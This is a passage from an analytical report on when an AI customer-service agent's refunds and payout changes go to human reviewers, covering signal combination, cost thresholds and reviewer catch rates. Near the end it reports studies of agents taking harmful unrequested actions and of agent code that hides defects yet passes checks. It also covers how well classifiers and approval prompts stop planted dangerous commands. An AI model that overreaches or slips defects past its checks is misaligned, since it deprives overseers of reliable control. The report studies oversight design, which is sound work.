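Wang and colleagues' explanation is that emotional handoffs tended to come late in the chat, after anger had built up, and that workers who received an angry customer so late saw little chance of saving the chat and put in less effort. Technical handoffs and those started by workers came much earlier.

The records partly support this. Workers sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional handoff, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They also asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often, according to a language model's scores of the transcripts. They showed as much empathy as in other handoffs.

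Other causes could produce the same pattern. An angry customer may leave sooner, which would also reduce the number of messages. Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba paid workers per chat for chats that the agent could take, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to their other work, so they had little to gain from a long attempt to win back one customer.

The comparison between types of handoff is also weaker than the experiment as a whole, because the experiment randomized which workers had an agent but not which chats led to which handoff. The researchers matched chats on how they began, using the topic, the tone and urgency of the first message, the worker's record and the customer's tenure and status.

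Two customers may start by calmly asking about a late refund. One gets a clear answer and stays calm, while the other gets three useless replies, becomes angry and triggers an emotional handoff. The matching treats these chats as comparable, so the loss of 0.928 points includes the damage from the useless replies as well as any effect of the late handoff. Workers may also have stepped in early mainly where they saw that they could help, which would make their handoffs look better.

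A direct test would randomly assign half the chats to a handoff at the first sign of frustration and the rest to a handoff at the usual point. The system also dates from 2024, and newer agents may fail less often or in different ways. The retailer can reasonably offer a person early, because such offers are inexpensive, but it shouldn't expect to match Alibaba's percentages.

### Customers in distress

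Some customers need a person even if the agent is doing well. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest for people who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. The agent asks questions, classifies the case and directs the customer to a specialist team. A separate model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. It can then direct the customer to a phone line.

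The most prominent results come from simulations in which language models played about 3,000 customers, based on transcripts of real phone calls and past case records. The agent classified cases 20.0% to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, depending on the underlying model. When the bank's experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0%. Atreya and colleagues report no outcomes for live customers, and they give only gains over the old system, so readers can't tell how often the agent sends someone to the wrong team.

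The model that detects the need for a handoff exceeded 90% on both precision (the share of its handoffs that were justified) and recall (the share of necessary handoffs that it made). But the researchers measured both on test phrases, and precision depends on how often customers actually need a handoff.

If half the test phrases needed a handoff and the model scored exactly 90% on both measures, it would wrongly flag 10% of the other phrases. With the same error rates, if only 2% of live conversations needed a handoff, about one handoff in six would be justified. That could still be acceptable at a bank, where missing a customer in distress can do far more harm than an unnecessary phone call.

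Frustration was harder to judge than content. When a language model and human experts gave yes-or-no ratings of whether a conversation was likely to frustrate the customer, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. They agreed 79% to 92% of the time on whether the agent followed the rules, got its facts right, stayed relevant and summarized the case faithfully. A company that uses a model to detect frustration should therefore have people check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages before using the flags to decide when to hand off a conversation.

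A customer's own statement is more reliable than an inference from tone. For accessible service, Spain's law presumes that customers are vulnerable if they say they are. The retailer can apply the same rule more widely. If a customer writes that they need a refund to pay the rent, the software should offer a person at once, even if the message is calm.

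## How should the signals be combined?

By the time the agent proposes a refund, the retailer may have a critic's verdict, the amount, the customer's record and a few signs from the conversation. These signals can conflict. For example, the critic may flag no problem with a refund that the customer is requesting for the third time.

A company can combine the signals into one decision in four main ways. The simplest is to send a case to a person if any signal indicates a problem. The second is to add up points for each warning sign and send cases that score above a set total. The third is to estimate the probability of error from all the signals together and multiply it by the cost of an error. The fourth is to apply fixed rules first and use such an estimate only for the cases that the rules don't decide.

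### What one flag changes

Each design depends on how much a signal should change the estimated chance of error. For simplicity, suppose 5% of refunds and 5% of payout changes are wrong, instead of the 8% and 2% assumed earlier. The critic flags 60% of wrong actions and 10% of correct ones.

Of the 3,000 weekly refunds, 150 are then wrong and 2,850 are correct. The critic flags 90 of the wrong ones and 285 of the correct ones, so 90 of the 375 flagged refunds (24%) are wrong. Of the 2,625 unflagged refunds, 60 (2.3%) are wrong.

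Bayes' rule, the odds method used earlier for repeat contacts, gives the same result. The odds that a refund is wrong start at 1 to 19. A flag is six times as common among wrong refunds as among correct ones, so it raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.44, because 40% of wrong refunds and 90% of correct ones are not flagged.

Reviewing a refund saves money when the chance of error is above 10%, so flagged refunds should go to a person and unflagged ones should go through without review. With this rule, reviews cost 1,500 dollars a week and missed errors cost 2,400, or 3,900 dollars in total. Reviewing nothing would cost 6,000 dollars a week, and reviewing everything would cost 12,000.

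An unflagged payout change has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, which is above the 1% limit for payout changes. Skipping the review would lose about 9 dollars on average, more than twice the cost of the review, so every payout change should go to a person. To bring the error rate of unflagged changes below 1%, the critic would have to flag at least 83% of the wrong ones without raising more false alarms.

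At the earlier error rate of 2%, an unflagged payout change would have a 0.9% chance of error, just under the limit. Letting unflagged changes through would save about 40 cents each, but the saving disappears if the true error rate is above 2.2%. A retailer that has found 20 errors in 1,000 changes can't tell whether its true rate is 2.0% or 2.2%, so it should keep reviewing every payout change.

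### When two signals reflect the same problem

Suppose 20% of wrong refunds follow a repeat contact, compared with 10% of correct ones. A repeat contact then doubles the odds of an error. For a flagged refund, the odds rise from 6:19 to 12:19, which raises the probability of an error from 24% to 38.7%.

Like Shaikh's formula, this calculation assumes that the signals are independent among refunds with the same outcome. But the critic reads the conversation, so a customer's message such as "I already asked about this last week" may worsen the critic's score even if the refund is correct. The counts might then look like this.

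| Refund | Wrong | Correct | Actual chance of error | Estimate if the signals were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, repeat contact | 24 | 57 | 29.6% | 38.7% |
| Flagged, first contact | 66 | 228 | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Unflagged, repeat contact | 6 | 228 | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Unflagged, first contact | 54 | 2,337 | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The 38.7% is too high because the critic had already taken part of the repeat contact into account. In this case the mistake doesn't change any decision, since both figures for flagged refunds are above 10% and both for unflagged refunds are below it.

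Double counting does more harm when several weak signals add up. A repeat contact by itself doubles the odds of error, raising the chance from 5% to 9.5%, and the refund still goes through without review. If a reopened ticket doubles the odds again, the chance rises to 17% and the refund goes to a person. But if the software reopens a ticket whenever a customer makes a second contact, both signals record the same event, so the chance of error is still 9.5% and the review wastes money.

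### Sending a case to a person after any alarm

Suppose the retailer has three alarms, each of which goes off for 5% of correct refunds, independently of the others. A correct refund sets off none of them with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so 14.3% of correct refunds go to a person. That is about 406 false alarms a week, costing 1,630 dollars, compared with 570 dollars a week if the retailer had only one alarm. With ten alarms, 40% of correct refunds would go to a person. A company that adds an alarm after every incident can reach that rate without anyone having chosen it.

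Extra alarms also catch more errors, so this design isn't always wasteful. Its weakness is that it treats every alarm alike. An alarm that goes off for 10% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones only doubles the odds that a refund is wrong, bringing the probability to 9.5%. That isn't enough to justify a review on its own, but this design triggers one every time the alarm goes off.

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a design for company software that combines two signals, risk and uncertainty. An agent describes a task that has no access rules yet. A language model acting as judge lists the permissions the task needs, rates the task's risk and estimates its own uncertainty. A security officer must approve the task if either the risk or the uncertainty is above its threshold.

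In their example, the thresholds are 8.0 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 out of 1 for uncertainty. An agent plans to isolate a hacked database, which requires a firewall change (risk 9.5) and a restore from backup (risk 7.0). The judge uses the higher risk, 9.5, and rates its own uncertainty at 0.75. Either score is enough to send the task to a person. A routine sales report has a risk of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it goes ahead.

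Separate thresholds work well for these clear cases but poorly near the limits. A task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 would go ahead, although both values are high, while one with a risk of 8.1 and an uncertainty of 0.01 would go to a person. Fleming and colleagues illustrate the design with these two invented cases and report no measurements.

The design does give a plain reason for every handoff, which is a practical advantage. Fleming and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer that reason, such as the use of a high-risk firewall tool, so they know what to check. A retailer with two or three strong alarms and too few checked cases to fit a model can reasonably start with this design.

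### Adding up points

A points score lets strong signals count for more than weak ones. Suppose the retailer gives a payout change 4 points, a refund 2 and a lookup 0. It adds 3 points for a critic flag, 2 for a new device and 1 for a repeat contact, and a person reviews anything with 5 points or more.

| Action | Points | Expected loss | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with a critic flag | 5 | 9.60 dollars | Yes |
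| Payout change with no warning signs | 4 | About 9 dollars | No |
| Lookup with all three warning signs | 6 | At most 2 dollars | Yes |

A review costs 4 dollars, so the last two decisions are wrong. The tool's points represent the cost of an error, and the other points represent its probability. Expected loss is the product of the two, so a sum of points chosen by intuition can easily be a poor estimate of it. All three decisions would be right if a payout change got 7 points, a refund got 4 and a review was required at 7 points or more, but the retailer would have to calculate the expected losses to find those numbers.

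Points are easier to set if they measure only the probability and each tool has its own limit. Independent signals multiply the odds, so the logarithms of their multipliers can be added as points, with one point for each doubling of the odds. A critic flag is worth 2.6 points, the absence of a flag −1.2 and a repeat contact 1. A refund needs 1.1 points to justify a review. A payout change starts above its limit, so it needs −2.4 points to pass without review.

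*ClawSentry* and *Recursive Governance* show two ways of assigning points. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor that scores the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command, then takes the highest of the three to avoid counting one danger three times. The monitor adds weighted points for earlier risky actions in the session and for how little the company trusts the agent.

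In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the head of a business line gives each agent as a whole an impact score from 1 (it only retrieves information) to 10 (it can write directly to a trading or lending system without anyone confirming the action). The chief risk officer countersigns the score. This makes someone accountable for the score, but it doesn't test whether agents scored 10 cause more harm than those scored 5.

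A combined score can also stay low when one risk is serious and the others are minor. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) therefore checks each kind of risk against its own ceiling before considering the combined score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a score must not replace checks a company considers non-negotiable. The score should only determine whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

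### Fitting a probability of error

With enough checked cases, the retailer can let the data set the weights. Logistic regression is the usual starting point:

log-odds of error = b₀ + b₁ × critic flag + b₂ × repeat contact + ...

Each signal is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the fitting procedure chooses the values of b that best match the checked cases. For the 3,000 refunds in the table of counts, a flag multiplies the odds of error by about 13, and a repeat contact multiplies them by about 1.35. A repeat contact would multiply the odds by 2.25 if it were the only signal in the model, but its effect is smaller here because the flag already accounts for much of the same risk. For a flagged refund after a repeat contact, the model estimates a 28% chance of error, close to the actual 30%.

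When signals overlap heavily, a few new cases can shift weight from one signal to another. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Its model predicts whether a language model has misjudged a post or video under content moderation rules. It combines token probabilities, stated confidence and two answers that the language model can give, one for unclear evidence and one for an unclear rule.

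They then calibrate the result in one of two ways. Sigmoid calibration fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic calibration allows any curve that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more cases. The retailer should calibrate on cases it didn't use to fit the weights, because a model looks more accurate on the cases it was fitted to.

The combined score worked better on text than on video. For GPT-4o mini on text posts, AUROC rose from 0.84 with the best single token measure to 0.93 with the combined score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on short videos, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The video test contained only 45 errors, so some of the differences there may be due to chance.

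Bachar and colleagues also report that costs for GPT-4o mini on text fell by 71%, from 132 dollars to 38. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error but also subtracts the cost of each caught one, which counts the benefit twice. Reconstructing the costs from their published totals, with the benefit counted once, gives about 219 and 123 dollars, a 44% reduction. Reviewing nothing would cost 127 dollars, only slightly more than the lower figure. Such a small saving is to be expected, because they set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. The retailer has more to gain, since a review costs only 10% as much as a wrong refund.

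Companies often remove some correct cases before fitting, so that the model learns more from the rare errors. This makes the estimated probabilities of error too high. If half the training cases are wrong but only 5% of live refunds are, a fitted probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 5%. The retailer has to correct the probabilities before applying a threshold.

### Interactions, small samples and gaps in the data

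Some signals matter only in combination. A new device means little for an order lookup but a lot for a payout change. A logistic model misses this unless it includes an interaction term, the product of the two signals. The retailer can also fit a separate model for each tool.

Tree models find such combinations automatically. They split the cases repeatedly, for example first by tool and then by device, and estimate the error rate in each group. But each split leaves fewer errors in each group to learn from. Even if the retailer checked all of a week's 3,000 refunds, it would find only 24 wrong ones with both a flag and a repeat contact.

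The evidence favors starting with a simple model. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* condenses each agent run into 48 measures and fits a logistic model to them. With 100 to 400 runs on a set of factual questions, this model had a lower average error and varied much less between samples than neural networks or XGBoost, a popular tree method. A version that could discard measures did slightly better than the full model on the three main benchmarks. A retailer with a 5% error rate would need more than 400 cases, because 400 refunds would contain only about 20 errors.

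When a new customer has no record, the retailer can enter an average value and add a second signal that marks the record as missing. The model can then account for any link between missing records and errors. Many decision-tree programs accept missing values directly.

That method fails if values start to go missing for a new reason. A model trained only on refunds with critic scores hasn't learned how to handle refunds during a critic outage. In *ClawSentry*, if an optional language-model check fails, the earlier decision stands and the software doesn't release an action that needed the check. During an outage, the retailer could use the amount alone and review refunds above 80 dollars, the point at which a 5% chance of error costs as much as a review.

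### Multiplying by the cost

Once the retailer has a probability of error, it can multiply that by the refund amount and review the case if the result is above 4 dollars. Flagged refunds have a 24% chance of error, so the retailer would review those above about 17 dollars. It would review unflagged refunds, which have a 2.3% chance, only above 175 dollars.

The next table applies several rules to the earlier breakdown of refunds by size. It counts each refund at its group's average amount (15, 40 or 190 dollars) and assumes that refunds of every size are equally likely to be wrong and that reviewers catch every error they see.

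| What goes to a person | Refunds reviewed | Losses prevented | Weekly saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and above 50 dollars | 38 | 1,710 dollars | 1,560 dollars |
| Above 50 dollars | 300 | 2,850 dollars | 1,650 dollars |
| Flagged | 375 | 3,600 dollars | 2,100 dollars |
| Flagged or above 50 dollars | 638 | 4,740 dollars | 2,190 dollars |
| Probability × amount above 4 dollars | 413 | 3,930 dollars | 2,280 dollars |

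Multiplying saves only 90 dollars a week more than sending every case with either alarm to a person, but it requires about a third fewer reviews, mainly because people no longer have to review flagged 15-dollar refunds. For a retailer with few reviewers, the reduction in reviews matters more than the extra savings.

### Keeping the costs out of the critic's prompt

The retailer could instead tell the critic what errors cost and ask for both a probability and a decision. There are two reasons not to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models often chose badly even when told the costs. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, found that stating the costs can change the probability itself.

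The study used 360 programming problems, each with one patch that passed its tests and one that failed. Four models estimated the chance that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. One version of the prompt weighted accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one equally. The other weighted accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily and stated the resulting threshold, a 9.1% chance of failure. Everything else stayed the same.

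Changing the costs should have affected only the decision, but the reported probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of that movement was random, since repeating an identical prompt also changed the answers. Kudum and colleagues subtracted this random variation in a smaller set of cases and found a remaining shift of 2 to 7 points, which was clear for three of the four models. Mistral's model repeated the stated threshold as its own estimate in 37 of 80 cases where the other evidence was reassuring.

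The next table shows the average loss per problem, counting 10 for accepting a bad patch and 1 for rejecting a good one. Rejecting every patch would give an average loss of 1.00.

| Model | Model decides | Code decides, model saw the 10:1 costs | Code decides, model saw equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
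| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Moving the threshold into code helped only a little while the prompt still showed the 10:1 costs. Removing those costs from the prompt produced most of the improvement. Even then, the code accepted at most 2.25% of patches, which is little different from rejecting them all.

Kudum and colleagues also tested a fuller version of the design. The reviewing model was given no costs, a second model (the monitor) produced its own failure score, and a logistic model combined the two models' scores. With equal costs, code accepted 58% to 68% of patches, and the average loss was 0.07 lower than with the reviewing model's calibrated score alone. With 10:1 costs, the code accepted none.

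The retailer's 10% threshold for refunds is close to the 9.1% threshold for patches, but refunds start with much lower odds of failure. Half the patches were bad, so the evidence had to cut the odds of failure from 1:1 to 1:10 before code could accept one. Refunds start at 1:19, which is already low enough. Payout changes also start at 1:19, but their odds have to fall fivefold, to 1:99, and the absence of a critic flag cuts them only 2.25-fold.

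Another test supports doing the Bayes calculation in code. Kudum and colleagues gave the models a warning or an all-clear with a stated reliability of 55%, 80% or 95%. An 80% reliable warning should multiply the odds of failure by four. In 11 of 12 comparisons, doing the multiplication in code produced more accurate probabilities than letting the models revise their own estimates. The retailer should therefore ask its critic only how likely the refund is to be wrong, without mentioning the 40 dollars or the 10%.

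### Fixed rules first, then a score

The last design uses fixed rules for cases that don't need an estimate. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, applies fixed tiers before a classifier. Meta runs a larger system of this kind, called RADAR, which decides which changes can go into the company's code without a human reviewer (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*).

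Some of these changes come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are preset prompts for jobs such as deleting unused code. A change from a runbook has to pass four kinds of check.

1. The runbook needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reversed changes, few rejections by people and enough accepted changes to judge. A daily cap limits how many changes it can make.
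2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law.
3. A trained model scores the risk that the change will cause an incident. Trusted runbooks can pass with a score among the safest 50% of changes, while others must be among the safest 20%.
4. A language model reads the change. It has to find no sign of risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

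RADAR sends a change to a person if it fails any check, so it is also an any-alarm design, with the checks that are easiest to run first. Meta can tolerate many false alarms because people would have had to review those changes without RADAR. For the retailer, however, each false alarm adds a review to a refund that could have passed.

RADAR has examined 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them (62%) into the code. Changes RADAR examined were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so these figures don't show how well the checks work. Both rates would look good even if the language model approved everything it read. Adams and colleagues didn't assign changes at random or test the system with one check removed.

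They report that median review time was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. They also claim that the median time to complete a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) measures what a score adds to fixed rules in simulated sales negotiations. The system sends a quote to a manager if the profit margin is below 5% or the discount is above 8%. For other quotes, a language model chooses whether to commit and whether to involve the manager, and uncertain cases go to the salesperson. Of 1,512 decisions, the fixed rules sent 42.5% to a manager, 19.5% went to the salesperson, and the software settled the other 38.0%.

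The rules missed 49 quotes whose margin fell below the limit the next day. With the model added, the system sent 11 of these to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. People saw 69% of the risky quotes that the rules had missed, but they had to review 40% of all the quotes that the rules had left open. The score was useful, though far from precise. The prices came from a trading game rather than real sales.

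The retailer can keep its earlier rules for lookups, payout changes, impossible refunds, running totals and requests for a person, and use the fitted probability only for the remaining refunds. Those are also the cases with enough volume to fit it.

### Removing one signal at a time

A signal that predicts errors well by itself may add little to the others. To measure what a signal adds, the retailer can remove it, refit the model and compare the weekly saving on later cases with and without it. Removing the signal without refitting would exaggerate its value, because the model wouldn't be adjusted to make better use of the remaining signals.

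The retailer should also remove related signals as a group. If a repeat contact and a reopened ticket contain the same information, removing only one of them won't make the results worse, and the retailer could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Bachar and colleagues removed groups of signals in this way. For most models, removing token probabilities raised costs the most. Removing stated confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%. The study's two special answers for unclear cases helped most with two of the Gemini models.

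Other tests found more overlap between signals. In Kudum and colleagues' study, the monitor's score alone was more accurate than those of three of the four reviewing models, and adding those models didn't improve on it. Interaction terms and tree models didn't reliably help either. In Liu and Du's system, by contrast, showing the model eight similar past cases raised its AUROC for risky quotes outside the rules from 0.63 to 0.78.

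No published test appears to compare a critic's score, the tool and the customer's history as predictors of the same agent's errors. *ShopEase* (2026) comes close, testing a customer support agent without customer records, without memory and without handoffs. But it measures the quality of the replies, such as how personal they are, not which signals predict mistakes.

The retailer can run part of the comparison on its own example. The critic and the amount together save 2,280 dollars a week. Removing the amount reduces the saving by 180 dollars, to 2,100, while removing the critic reduces it by 630, to 1,650. A critic that costs 690 dollars a week, the earlier figure for a judge model, would cost more than it adds here, even though it looks valuable on its own.

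The retailer can avoid most of that expense by running the critic only on refunds where a flag could change the decision to review. In the example, a 15-dollar refund isn't worth reviewing even with a flag, and a 190-dollar refund is worth reviewing even without one. A flag matters only for the 900 refunds between 25 and 50 dollars. Running the critic on those alone, at 23 cents each, costs 207 dollars a week and keeps the whole 630-dollar gain.

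## How many cases can people review, and how many errors do they catch?

Every saving calculated so far assumes that reviewers catch all the errors in the cases they review, and that the retailer has enough reviewers for every case worth sending. In practice, reviewers approve some wrong refunds, and a team can review only a limited number of cases a week. Both limits change which cases should go to a person.

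### The cost rule when reviewers miss errors

The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong actions shown to reviewers that they stop. Letting an action through still costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Reviewing it now costs c_l plus the errors that get past the reviewer, which come to (1 − h) × (1 − p) × c_w. Review is the cheaper choice when

c_l < h × (1 − p) × c_w

so the chance of error, 1 − p, has to be above c_l/(h × c_w). If reviewers catch everything, this is the original rule. If they catch half the errors, the chance of error has to be twice as high before a review pays.

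| Catch rate | Refund worth reviewing if the chance of error is above | Payout change worth reviewing if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 25% | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | never | 10% |

A refund that the critic flags is wrong 24% of the time, so its expected loss is $9.60. A $4 review pays only if reviewers catch more than about 42% of the errors (4/9.60). A flagged payout change is just as likely to be wrong, but its expected loss is $96, so a catch rate above 4.2% is enough. For an unflagged payout change, which has a 2.3% chance of error, reviewers need to catch about 44%.

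When reviewers miss many errors, each review is worth less, so under the rule, fewer cases justify a review until the reviewing improves.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The two groups followed incorrect AI advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than that. Suppose the retailer's reviewers wrongly refuse 6% of correct refunds, and each wrong refusal costs 20 dollars in complaints and repeat work. Since 76% of flagged refunds are correct, this adds 91 cents to the average cost of a review and raises the catch rate needed from 42% to 51%.

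### How Claude Code users answer approval prompts

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People may read plans more carefully because one plan determines many later steps. Users probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, though, rather than because the plan has an error.

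Reviewers who approve 97% of commands may still be careful, because most commands are harmless. But if a company knows how many cases are wrong, it can use the approval rate to work out the largest share of errors its reviewers could be catching. For example, 24% of the retailer's flagged refunds are wrong. If its reviewers approved 97% of all flagged refunds, they would reject only 3%, and so stop at most one error in eight.

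Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

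Testers did little to make up for the classifier's mistakes. They stopped six (5%) of the 116 commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the retailer's reviewers had the same trouble with errors the critic misses, checking unflagged payout changes would lose money, because reviewers need to catch 44% of the errors to break even.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, so a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the experiment.

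Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm.

Programmers answer prompts in the middle of other work, while refund reviewers only judge refunds. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reason for caution about routine approval prompts, but a poor estimate for the retailer. If it did apply to the retailer, only the flagged payout changes would be worth reviewing.

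### Higher catch rates in independent studies

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. In one group, 34 participants allowed or refused each of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time.

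The approval rate depended heavily on the action. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those approvals may not be mistakes, since a traveler might welcome the call.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on how sure reviewers say they are.

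These catch rates range from 14% to 60%, which includes the 42% required for a flagged refund. The retailer therefore can't settle the question from published figures and has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

### Why people miss rare errors

Part of the spread may come from how often errors appear. In Yan's study, seven in 18 actions were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Psychologists have long studied how rarity affects detection using pictures, such as luggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the pictures but 30% when they appeared in one picture in a hundred.

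*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't clearly change. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

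In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Refund reviewers compare records instead of scanning pictures, so these numbers may not carry over to them. Yan's results also suggest that raising the share of bad actions in the queue may not help reviewers catch many more of them. For a second group of participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten to judge, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that judged every action.

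The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that without such bursts, feedback after every answer made people even less willing to report rare targets, perhaps because it kept confirming that nothing was there.

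The retailer could try starting a shift by giving reviewers a short batch of refunds known to be wrong, with feedback, but the benefit may not last long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

### When the reviewer sees the agent's answer first

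A reviewer at an approval gate starts with a proposed answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. According to the report, the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

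*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect. Pathologists abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments with correct advice, so 7% isn't the share of wrong suggestions that they accepted. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Human checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common there, and a clinician who remembers the conversation can recognize a wrong word at once. Missing information is harder to spot because nothing on the page shows that it was left out.

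A refund reviewer wasn't part of the conversation, so the screen has to include the information they need to judge the case independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. For a large refund, the retailer could hide the agent's proposal until the reviewer has entered an amount, as suggested earlier for the critic. This takes longer, so it suits cases with high expected losses.

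A better display can raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. One display listed the agent's steps, and the other added a checklist of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the first and 77% with the second, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. With the checklist, participants who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but those who missed one were more confident (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

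The checklist repeated the agent's own claims, so it could show a green check mark next to a requirement the agent had failed to meet. The retailer should base these marks on its own records and leave a requirement unmarked if software can't verify it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be reversed. It cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a company shouldn't treat 200 quick approvals as evidence that a tool is safe. AWS suggests showing similar past decisions and explaining scores in plain language. For a refund, the screen might read: "This refund pays 40 dollars to a card added today and cannot be reversed. The parcel arrived 41 days ago, and returns close after 30 days. About one in four refunds with this warning is wrong."

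### Choosing 600 cases a week

Suppose the retailer's reviewers can handle 600 cases a week and catch 80% of errors of every kind. More than 600 cases a week pass the cost rule, so the retailer should rank them by the loss that review is expected to prevent, which is the chance of an error times its cost times the catch rate.

| Case | Number a week | Expected loss | Loss averted by a review | Reviews |
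|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged payout change | 125 | 96.00 dollars | 76.80 dollars | 125 |
| Flagged refund | 375 | 9.60 dollars | 7.68 dollars | 375 |
| Unflagged payout change | 875 | 9.14 dollars | 7.31 dollars | 100 |
| Unflagged refund | 2,625 | 0.91 dollars | 0.73 dollars | 0 |

The 600 reviews cost 2,400 dollars and prevent about 13,210 dollars in losses. Flagged payout changes take up a fifth of the reviewers' time and provide almost three quarters of the benefit, so reviewers should always check them before refunds.

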